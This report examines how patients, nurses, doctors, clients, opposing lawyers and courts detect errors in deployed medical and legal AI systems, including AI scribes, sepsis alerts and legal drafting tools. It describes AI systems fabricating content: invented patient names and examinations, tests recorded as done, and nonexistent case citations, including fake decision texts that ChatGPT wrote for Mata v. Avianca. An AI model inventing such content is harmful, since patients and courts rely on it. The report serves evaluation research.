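Leniency is a familiar problem in ratings of doctors, but some features of these studies could have raised the scores even if every rater was frank. The ratings in the AMIE study come only from people who completed the conversation and went to their appointment. Of the 114 patients who started a conversation, five could not finish because of system failures, and seven others dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the study's protocol.

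Patients' ratings of AMIE also partly reflect a doctor's help, which they would not have in an unsupervised service. Supervising doctors held a discussion straight after the conversation, with instructions to correct any errors, and patients filled in the questionnaire after that. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the scores.

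After the study's first 50 conversations, the team replaced the system's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. The researchers expected little loss of quality, but the combined ratings cover both versions. They did not compare the two, and with only about 45 patient surveys for each, a comparison could have detected only a large difference.

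Raters were rarely chosen independently. All eight doctors who evaluated AMIE were co-authors of the paper. They compared its diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without knowing which were AMIE's, although they could sometimes guess. When they rated AMIE's conversations, they knew from the questions on the form that they were rating an AI system. Ruijin Hospital's selection of patients was better, because it invited everyone eligible and nearly all replied. But it surveyed them at discharge, too early for them to report a rehabilitation plan that failed at home.

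Researchers could use the existing AMIE data, without recruiting new patients, to test directly whether each group detects problems that the others miss. They would list every concern raised by the patients, treating clinicians, supervisors and individual evaluators for each of the 98 encounters, then have independent doctors check each concern against the transcript and the later medical record. The result would be imprecise with so few encounters, but it would show which confirmed problems each group had found alone.

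## Audits and field studies of AI errors that passed a reviewing clinician

AI scribes draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and the clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that, in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device as long as a clinician reviews the summary. How well this review protects patients depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how many the clinician catches. Researchers know much more about the errors in drafts than about the share that clinicians catch.

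### Errors in notes from three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. They used 57 recordings of UK primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 American outpatient encounters and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes, none of them from live care.

AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, usually looking for one kind of error each time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these as important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each of those with the full transcript. Both were instructed to reject a proposed error if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements.

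This left 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors, because several passes often found the same one. At least one finding appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The largest groups were:

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 111 | 33 | Paracetamol recorded at half the prescribed dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A man called John Smith described as a woman |
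| Spoken diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gives only the advice |
| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" replaced by a specific calendar date |
| Examination recorded after a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | Examination findings for a rash that the doctor said they could not examine |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that reception had yet to arrange |

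The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues had no doctors' notes for comparison, so their results do not show that scribes are worse than the doctors they assist. They cite one supplier's own study, which reported hallucinations (invented content) in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes.

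### How the counting method changes the rate

To see how much the result depended on the reviewers' instructions, Fox and colleagues took 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, and compared four ways of judging them:

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
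| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could therefore produce a reported error rate of "about one in four" or "nearly all". Fox and colleagues do not claim that either is the true rate. They argue that an error rate means little unless the buyer knows how the supplier counted errors, so they published their own prompts and verdicts.

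Two clinicians checked separate samples and upheld 32 of 33 findings. But the samples also contained 13 possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. The clinicians may have had a lower threshold than the models. Alternatively, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians asked to check a flagged error may tend to agree with it.

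The strict instruction also affects which kinds of error the models accept. They accepted 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions, because deciding that something should have been in a note takes more judgement than finding that a statement has no basis in the transcript. Omissions made up 23% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. In related work by the same team, AI checkers were good at recognising notes with added or altered content but close to chance with notes that had missing content. A hospital that replaces human reviewers with an AI checker may therefore miss many omissions.

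### What the signing clinician catches

Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of these errors a clinician would have corrected. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, come closer to this because they asked doctors about drafts from their own visits. At UC Davis Health in California, 31 volunteers used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of its 7,545 notes. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

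These doctors knew more than an outside expert would because they had been in the room. However, the form defined an omission as something the doctor would have included, so it could not capture information that only the patient thought important.

Doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes completely unchanged, according to editing records. This may reflect inattention, but the unchanged notes could also all have been faultless, since the doctors reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they evaluated.

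If the 5.3% applied to every note in the pilot, about 400 drafts contained a potentially serious error. Nobody measured what share of these errors reviewers caught. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about an eighth. At that rate, roughly 50 of the 400 errors would have reached the signed record.

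That estimate may be optimistic, because speech recognition errors are often obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". A doctor skimming the note will probably notice that word, but a false examination finding that sounds plausible doesn't stand out in the same way. *For the record* also notes that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

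*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that edits to notes from 200 encounters most often concerned clinical facts, such as orders (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), while only 7.2% concerned language style. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians edit the assessment and plan section most heavily. An invented examination or a wrong family history usually appears elsewhere in the note, where it may get less attention.

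Surveys of clinicians cannot establish how many AI errors pass review, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. A low rate of use limits the harm from bad drafts, but it doesn't measure errors in the drafts that staff send.

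Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, that editing an AI-drafted reply may take longer than writing one from scratch. A doctor under time pressure therefore has a reason to edit less than the draft needs.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of editing a model's answers in a study of nine ophthalmologists, who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text directly, but it introduced errors. Many of the doctors' edits adapted a generic answer to local practice. An expert from another hospital might have approved the generic answer because nothing in it was medically wrong.

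Doctors' edits do not always improve AI drafts. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed notes and messages that a version of Google's AMIE had drafted after simulated consultations. They often edited the notes, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and management plans. A few of the edits could still have corrected important errors, since rare errors barely affect average ratings.

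### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

Medical experience reduces the problem without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

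| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the UC Davis doctors had missed serious errors as often as the very experienced radiologists did, about 220 of the 400 would have passed review, rather than 50. Neither figure is a forecast, and the tasks differ: a radiologist forms an opinion from an image, while a doctor reading a draft note can compare it with a conversation from the same day. But the gap shows why a hospital needs to measure how often its own clinicians catch errors before it relies on their sign-off as a safeguard.

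One possible remedy is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Inaccurate predictions made their treatment decisions worse. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance. Reviewers of a scribe's note could make a similar mistake if they assume that a patient has no allergies because they see no allergy warning.

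Automation bias also complicates any rating scheme that runs for months. If staff report fewer errors in the sixth month than in the first, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped looking for them. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes that nobody edits as a sign of changing vigilance. If that share rises while independent audits find the same error rate, staff are probably paying less attention.

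### Errors that a patient could recognise

A patient reading the notes in the census would immediately recognise three kinds of error: an invented name or sex, an examination recorded for a telephone consultation, and an ECG recorded as done when it has not yet happened. These account for 167 of the 618 findings (27%). The share would be smaller in a system linked to the patient's record, because most of the invented identities would disappear.

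The doctor knows these things too, so the patient has no special knowledge for catching such errors. But the patient was there and has fewer notes to read, which makes them useful as a second reader. Patients have already done this with notes written by people. Some of those surveyed by Bell and colleagues reported that their notes recorded examinations that had never taken place.

In other cases the patient is best placed to notice the error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations through an interpreter. When the interpreter mistranslated or left out something the patient had said, one scribe carried the error into the note in eight of ten cases and the other in all ten. In one consultation the interpreter dropped the patient's remark about not hearing well. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language cannot know that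 the remark is missing, but the patient can notice if the note is available in a language he or she reads.

In one chest-pain consultation in the census, the patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, yet the note listed an aspirin allergy. If that was wrong, staff might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. No expert could check the entry from the recording, but the patient could easily have confirmed or corrected it.

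Patients would be less useful for catching other errors in the census. One note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of ibuprofen, and a patient who knows only the brand name on the packet might miss the error. Another note gave a blood sugar result as 7.0% instead of about 7.7%.

Ordinary satisfaction surveys would probably not reveal these errors. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, patient satisfaction did not change when doctors began using a scribe, and the doctors themselves checked a random sample of notes for safety. To use what patients know, a clinic would have to show them the note and ask, for example, whether the recorded examination took place and whether the medicine list is right.

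### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Nurses often deal with a different kind of AI, which warns staff that a patient may be deteriorating. The best-documented example, now several years old, is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, up to four hours ahead. Rapid response nurses monitored every emergency patient remotely on a tablet. If the system rated a patient as high risk or already septic, a nurse read the patient's record and telephoned the emergency doctor. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports about 21 such patients a day during the pilot.

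Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, found that the hospital's adoption of the system disrupted working relationships, and that nurses did most of the work of repairing them, much of it hidden and undervalued. Nurses were now telling more senior doctors what to consider, based on software whose output could not be explained. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how nurses learned the team's schedules and asked doctors how they were doing, to gauge their mood. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), one nurse described opening each call with a detail from the patient's record to show that it wasn't a cold call.

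A test of the model's predictions would not measure the nurses' work at all. That work can also hide faults, because a clumsy system may perform well for as long as skilled nurses compensate for it. A hospital that copied the software without the nurses could get much worse results. It would therefore be useful to ask nurses what they have to do to make the system work, as well as whether they have concerns about it.

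Doctors, however, were more critical of Sepsis Watch than nurses were. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency doctors about four months after its launch. Nurses praised the system's accuracy, while doctors described false alarms and missed cases. One doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Another said that ordering blood cultures reliably triggered a call an hour later, so the system was flagging patients the doctor already suspected of having sepsis.

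Automation bias could explain some of the nurses' confidence, since they used the system all day. But they had also received data on its successes, and three of the eight had helped to develop the programme, compared with one of the seven doctors. The two groups also saw different cases, because nurses started from the patients the system had flagged, while doctors also treated those it had missed. A survey of only the nurses, who were the main users, would have found few complaints about missed sepsis.

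When nurses decide whether to pass an alert to a doctor, they are in effect rating it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a sepsis programme at another hospital, where nurses passed on about 55% of alerts. The patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics promptly, though nurses may have chosen the clearest cases to pass on. A hospital could review the other 45%, which are not necessarily false alarms, without asking anyone to fill in a form.

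### Recent accounts from nurses

Nurses' complaints about hospital AI have also become part of labour disputes, and hospitals and suppliers have products to defend. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in 2026, includes claims from all sides:

| Claim | Who makes it | What others say |
|---|---|---|
| A sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order fluids that could have harmed a patient with failing kidneys | Adam Hart, emergency nurse in Nevada | A doctor reportedly intervened and ordered a different treatment; the hospital would not discuss the case |
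| BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, gave vague alerts, and nurses noticed deterioration sooner | Melissa Beebe, nurse and union representative at UC Davis | The hospital says it did not adopt the device because the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors |
| About half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false | Elven Mitchell, intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente | Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously |
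| Epic's widely used sepsis model was much less accurate than its marketing suggested | Later evaluations | Epic says studies found better outcomes and that a newer version performs better |
| Sofiya, an AI agent that telephones patients before heart procedures, saved over 200 nursing hours in five months | The director of the Mount Sinai unit that uses it | A Mount Sinai nurse testified that nurses still have to check its work |

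The evidence is strongest for the Epic model and the decision to drop BioButton. Outside evaluations tested the Epic model, and the nurse and the hospital agree about the decision on BioButton. The hospital did not confirm that nurses had noticed deterioration sooner. The evidence for Hart's case is mainly his own account.

If that account is accurate, a review of the alert alone would probably have missed the failure. The patient had dangerously low blood pressure and may well have had sepsis, so an expert could have marked the alert as correct. The danger came from a protocol that turned the alert into an order for fluids, and from a colleague who followed the protocol after Hart had pointed out the dialysis catheter. Hart was able to notice the catheter because he was examining the patient.

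Even if Mitchell's estimate were exact, one real emergency for every false alarm would be a good result for most screening methods, so the estimate would not show that the monitoring had failed. His stronger complaint is that hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. The hospital could check this by comparing the times of false alarms with delays in those patients' care.

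## Legal services: ratings by clients, lawyers and court users, and what they imply for legal AI

In a lawsuit, a professional on the other side reads every document and may win by finding a mistake, whereas a nurse who reports a faulty discharge summary gains little from it. Researchers have barely studied ratings of legal AI, but they have compared how several groups judge legal advisers, and lawyers have long rated judges. Court records now also include hundreds of AI errors that lawyers missed and someone else caught.

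### Four ways to judge a legal adviser

Legal aid is state funding for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Between 1997 and 1999, the agency that ran it in England and Wales tested contracts with solicitors' firms and with not-for-profit advice agencies, where few of the staff were lawyers. Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003), in *Contesting Professionalism*, compared the two kinds of provider on problems such as debt, housing, employment and welfare benefits. They used four sources:

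- Clients returned 867 usable questionnaires, a response rate of 28%.
- Seven experienced solicitors read closed files and marked each from 1 to 5, with 3 for threshold competence.
- Four test clients, recruited from acting and market research, took invented problems to providers who did not know which visitors were genuine.
- Advisers recorded the outcomes of 82,705 cases.

The file reviewers resemble expert reviewers of AI output, since they worked from documents and did not speak to the adviser.

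| Measure | Solicitors' firms | Advice agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who rated the service excellent or very good | 70% | 76% |
| Files below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |
| Files above threshold competence | 24% | 41% |
| Planned test visits with problems of access | 5 of 33 | 5 of 12 |

The agencies also had better outcomes. After adjustment for other differences, solicitors were about a quarter as likely as the agencies to obtain a positive financial result in welfare benefits cases, and about half as likely in employment cases. The agencies' advantage in file review also remained after adjustment, but their advantage in client satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

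Client ratings, file reviews and outcomes therefore all favoured the same kind of provider. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because three unrelated measures would all favour the same one of two groups a quarter of the time by chance. A stronger test would compare each client's rating with the reviewer's mark for the same case, to see whether the clients who received poor advice were the dissatisfied ones.

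The test clients' reports showed the opposite, with more concerns about the quality of advice at the agencies, although the difference was not significant. Both results could be right, because test clients attended only a first interview, often with a volunteer when they went to an agency, while the file reviewers mostly saw the work of paid specialists.

Test clients also found problems with access that neither genuine clients nor file reviewers could have reported. Five solicitors' firms declined to see them, and five agencies saw them only after they persisted through closed doors, long queues or refusals to make an appointment. Moorhead and Sherr studied access again with more test clients in *An Anatomy of Access* (2002). A person who gives up before being seen has no file for an expert to read and receives no questionnaire. People who abandon a legal chatbot halfway through are in the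 same position.

### What satisfied clients could not know

Moorhead and colleagues asked clients only about things they could reasonably assess, such as whether the adviser listened, had enough time and told them what was happening. They write that clients' views "tell us very little about the key issues for quality", such as whether the advice was correct. Patients have much the same difficulty judging the technical quality of medical answers.

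Agencies arranged new repayment terms in 89% of their debt cases and simply challenged the debt's validity in 4%, compared with 52% and 31% for solicitors. The agencies may have decided that a challenge would not help, or they may have lacked the skill or legal right to bring one. Either way, a client paying off a debt in manageable instalments may be grateful to the adviser and never learn that the debt could have been challenged.

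Clients of the agencies were more likely to give their advisers the top mark for "really standing up for their rights" (67% against 58%). These ratings cover every type of case, so they do not prove that debt clients were mistaken. But the item may largely have measured how supportive the adviser seemed, even though it sounds like a measure of how vigorously the adviser pursued the case.

Of the three groups of solicitors in the pilot, the one paid a fixed amount for a minimum number of cases did the worst work. Moorhead and colleagues suspect that unrestrained competition would push providers to focus on what clients can see, above all cost, at the expense of quality. A supplier of legal AI that competed on user ratings would have a similar incentive to improve speed and tone before accuracy.

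### Lawyers' ratings of judges

In judicial performance evaluation, people who deal with a judge at work rate the judge's conduct and competence. Several American states run official programmes, which may survey jurors, litigants and court staff as well as lawyers. The results can help judges improve and help voters decide whether to keep them.

Nevada shows what can go wrong when only lawyers rate judges. The state elects nearly all its judges but had no official programme for evaluating them, according to *After Long Hiatus, Las Vegas Review-Journal Plans to Bring Back Evaluations* (2019) by IAALS, a research centre on the American legal system. The Las Vegas Review-Journal filled the gap from 1992 by surveying lawyers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Its 2019 survey, described in the newspaper's *Clark County lawyers think 11 judges should be voted out of office*, covered 89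 judges and asked about bias, behaviour, courtesy and legal knowledge, and whether each judge should stay in office. The newspaper repeated the survey for 101 judges in 2025.

Gill, Lazos and Waters (2011), in *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?*, found that female judges and judges from ethnic minorities scored consistently and significantly lower, and that objective measures of performance could not explain the gap. This is better evidence of bias than most studies of doctors' ratings provide, because those studies usually have no independent measure of performance. But objective measures may miss part of what makes a good judge, so the finding does not prove bias. Gill and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with unconscious bias.

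The scores matter because voters know little else about the candidates. Gill calls the survey one of the main sources of information for the county's voters in an article quoted in the American Judges Association's *"Judging the Judges" Tilts Against Women* (2014). In *2016 Clark County Judicial Primary Voter Guide*, Gill (2016) recommends a rough correction for voters to apply, adding 10 to 12 points to the scores of female judges and 15 to 18 to those of minority judges. The scores are the percentages of lawyers who want to retain the judge, so applying both corrections to a minority woman with 80% would take her past 100%. Her correction, like full adjustment of doctors' scores, treats the whole gap as bias.

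The newspaper's executive editor said in 2019 that the survey had a strong record of identifying the strongest and weakest judges. A survey of lawyers cannot establish that by itself, however many reply. Ratings by jurors or court staff would at least show whether the gap appears only among lawyers, who win and lose cases before the judges they rate. A law firm that asks only its own lawyers about a drafting tool also relies on one group with a stake in the answer.

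### Who could rate a legal AI system

At least five groups deal with the output of legal AI. The entries below are inferences from what each group handles:

| Rater group | Well placed to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Wrong facts about their own case; advice they cannot follow | Wrong law; options that nobody mentioned |
| Paralegals | Citations that lead nowhere; wrong dates and forms | A poor choice of legal argument |
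| Supervising lawyers | Weak arguments; advice that does not suit the client | Errors in cases they do not look up |
| Opposing counsel | Invented or misused authorities in court documents | Anything confidential or never filed |
| Clerks and judges | Conflicts between the two sides' accounts of the law | Work that never reaches a court |

A supervising lawyer's check is an everyday form of expert review. In the United States and many other countries, the lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for its accuracy, even if another person or an AI system wrote the draft.

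### Fabricated citations that passed a lawyer

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It contained 1,398 in early May 2026, and the software vendor Vaquill reports a count of 2,184 on 10 October 2026.

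These totals imply just over five new entries a day in both periods, so the list has grown quickly in 2026 but at a steady pace. That pace may reflect how many entries one researcher can add, as well as lawyers' habits. Charlotin told Bloomberg in December, when he was adding five or six a day, that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers and litigants have drafted with AI.

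Many entries are not failures of expert review, because they concern people who represented themselves. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the database in early May, 28 concerned such people and 18 concerned lawyers. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* separately counts American decisions involving a lawyer, with 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. In an analysis of 114 cases involving lawyers, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that about 90% of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms, where there may be no colleague to check a draft.

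In some of the other four entries, the errors reached a judge's or arbitrator's decision. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI in a Georgia case. The state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on authorities that did not exist.

Lawyers do not always check their citations properly, even when directly challenged. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, opposing counsel and the court questioned the citations. The lawyers stood by them at first and, as Charlotin records, submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

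### Errors that are harder to catch

Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, but checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer because somebody has to read it. Of the 50 entries from May, 42 involved at least some invented material, and only six involved misquotation or misrepresentation alone. AI systems may invent cases more often than they misuse real ones, but it is at least as likely that courts catch invented cases more often.

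Lawyers' accounts support the second explanation. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, one participant described asking commercial research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer could sound reasonable and cite a real case that did not support it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that software which only confirms that a case exists would miss such errors.

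Tools built for lawyers, which retrieve real documents before answering, hallucinate less but still do so. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and others that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. General chatbots probably also fabricate citations less often than they once did, but the improvement has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that named a nonexistent or wrong case fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

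Automated checking can help find errors in legal briefs, but it also raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents search for them. The best agent, based on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors overall, but only about half of the wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines the overall detection rate with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55.0%, which implies that about 41% of its warnings were correct. That share would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are much rarer than in the test.

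The agent found several genuine citation errors in briefs written before language models existed. Lawyers make these mistakes without AI too, so a count of errors in AI-assisted filings needs to be compared with a count from filings that lawyers wrote unaided.

### Opponents as paid critics

Bloomberg Government reports that opposing counsel often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes discover them. Opponents have a financial reason to look, whereas no hospital pays nurses for the errors they find in an AI scribe's notes. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that an Alabama court ordered a lawyer to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000.

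An opponent can keep checking a lawyer's filings as the case goes on. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyers found six non-existent cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's side blamed formatting errors and then cited more non-existent cases, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

Opposing lawyers still miss errors, or see them and say nothing. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the court itself noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief, and ten more that the brief had misrepresented. One of the judges asked the other side's lawyer why nobody had raised them. *Is this Citation on Point?* recounts that in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), California's Court of Appeal refused to award opposing counsel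 any money because they had not alerted the court to the fabrications, and had apparently learned of them only from the court.

Judges catch some errors that opponents miss, but nobody yet knows how many. Charlotin's database does not record who noticed each problem first. Adding that information would make it the largest available record of unique detection in legal AI.

Opponents are also selective critics. A lawyer who finds an invented case in the other side's brief will gladly report it, but has good reason not to mention that the brief omits the strongest defence. Adversarial checking is therefore likely to expose false statements but not omissions. Opponents may also exaggerate, for example by blaming a typing error on AI. Charlotin deals with this by generally excluding allegations that the court did not accept.

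If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court may grant a default judgment to the other side. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided this way. In 4% of them, or about eight cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award, and 32% had errors that needed correction before judgment. These results show how much a busy court can miss when nobody argues back, which is also the situation for a will or a letter of advice. They do not show that AI wrote the documents.

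AI might partly take the opponent's place. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students similar cases to review. An AI assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on requirements that involved searching through many documents.

### When clients find out

Legal mistakes are often harder for clients to notice than medical mistakes are for patients. A patient who receives the wrong treatment may feel worse within days, and even a missed cancer eventually produces symptoms. A client may never see any sign that their lawyer missed a claim, or that a case they settled for £10,000 was worth £30,000. A mistake in a will may come to light only after the client has died.

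Surveys usually come too early to capture this. The legal aid questionnaires went out in November 1999 to people whose cases had closed in the last week of August, as an IAALS summary notes. After three months, clients can judge whether an adviser returned calls, but not whether a repayment plan or a tenancy agreement will last.

Clients may not hear about a lawyer's errors even after a court has found them. In three of the 18 lawyers' cases from May, the judge ordered the lawyer to inform the client or give the client a copy of the decision. Charlotin records an earlier Indiana case with three fake citations in which the lawyer had to notify the client company's chief executive. These orders suggest that judges are not confident clients would otherwise find out.

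Clients can immediately spot some factual errors and omissions in a draft. An employee can say whether a draft claim gives the right date of dismissal, and a tenant can say whether it leaves out the landlord's promise to repair the boiler. A lawyer who reads only the draft might not notice either fault. Evaluators should ask clients about the draft before anyone files it, then survey them again much later about what happened.

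### Standards for AI legal help

Margaret Hagan, who directs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford, has done the most sustained work on what makes a good AI answer to a legal question. Her project began with people's own accounts of their housing, debt or family problems, which are the subject of *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help* (Hagan, 2023). *Measuring What Matters*, a 2024 conference paper, presents quality standards she developed through research with several groups.

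The lab publishes the resulting 22 criteria, which include plain language and visual design, as *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*. Legal aid lawyers, staff of court self-help centres and administrators of legal help websites reviewed the list. These reviewers may know a good deal about how the public misunderstands legal advice, but they are not the people who have to act on that advice.

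In a separate study, *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, Hagan (2024) asked community members how they would use AI for legal problems, which risks worried them and which tools they would value. She presents their answers as a counterweight to experts' assertions about what the public needs. Together the two studies provide something like the list of attributes that Alberta's scheme for doctors began with.

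The next step would be to have those people rate actual answers. Hagan's lab has built a "rating game" around real people's legal questions, and its *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* page invites housing law specialists to take part. Tenants could read the same answers and say what they would do next. Their responses could reveal answers that specialists approve but that would lead tenants to miss a court date.

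In Britain, the Legal Services Board's *LSB Public Panel AI Powered Legal Services* (2026) combined expert interviews, public workshops, an online community and a survey. Participants strongly supported AI's potential to widen access to justice and expected clear consumer protection. They were considering possible developments over the next 5 to 15 years, so their answers are expectations rather than reports of faults. No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have collected ratings of one working legal AI system from clients, professional users and the courts that receive its output.

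## A worked scheme for a deployed AI system, and how to test it

A hospital that wants nurses and patients to report an AI system's mistakes can draw on published proposals, voluntary standards and a certification programme. These all recommend monitoring or feedback, but leave the hospital to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how many answers are enough.

### Existing proposals and rules

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who deals with an AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. An administrator collects the reports, looks for patterns and acts when one meets some condition. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital) or an outside body. A developer can fix the system but may ignore or conceal what it learns. An outside body can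 apply public pressure, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money.

Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that collecting reports achieves little unless someone analyses them together. American health agencies search their database of vaccine side effects for any that appear unusually often. Doctors had noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the database helped to show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the company concerned for a reply. The researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints.

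They also know of no reporting system for AI in mainstream use that resembles the one they propose. The proposed system's main weakness is that only people with a complaint report anything, so the administrator cannot tell whether the other users are satisfied or just didn't bother to respond.

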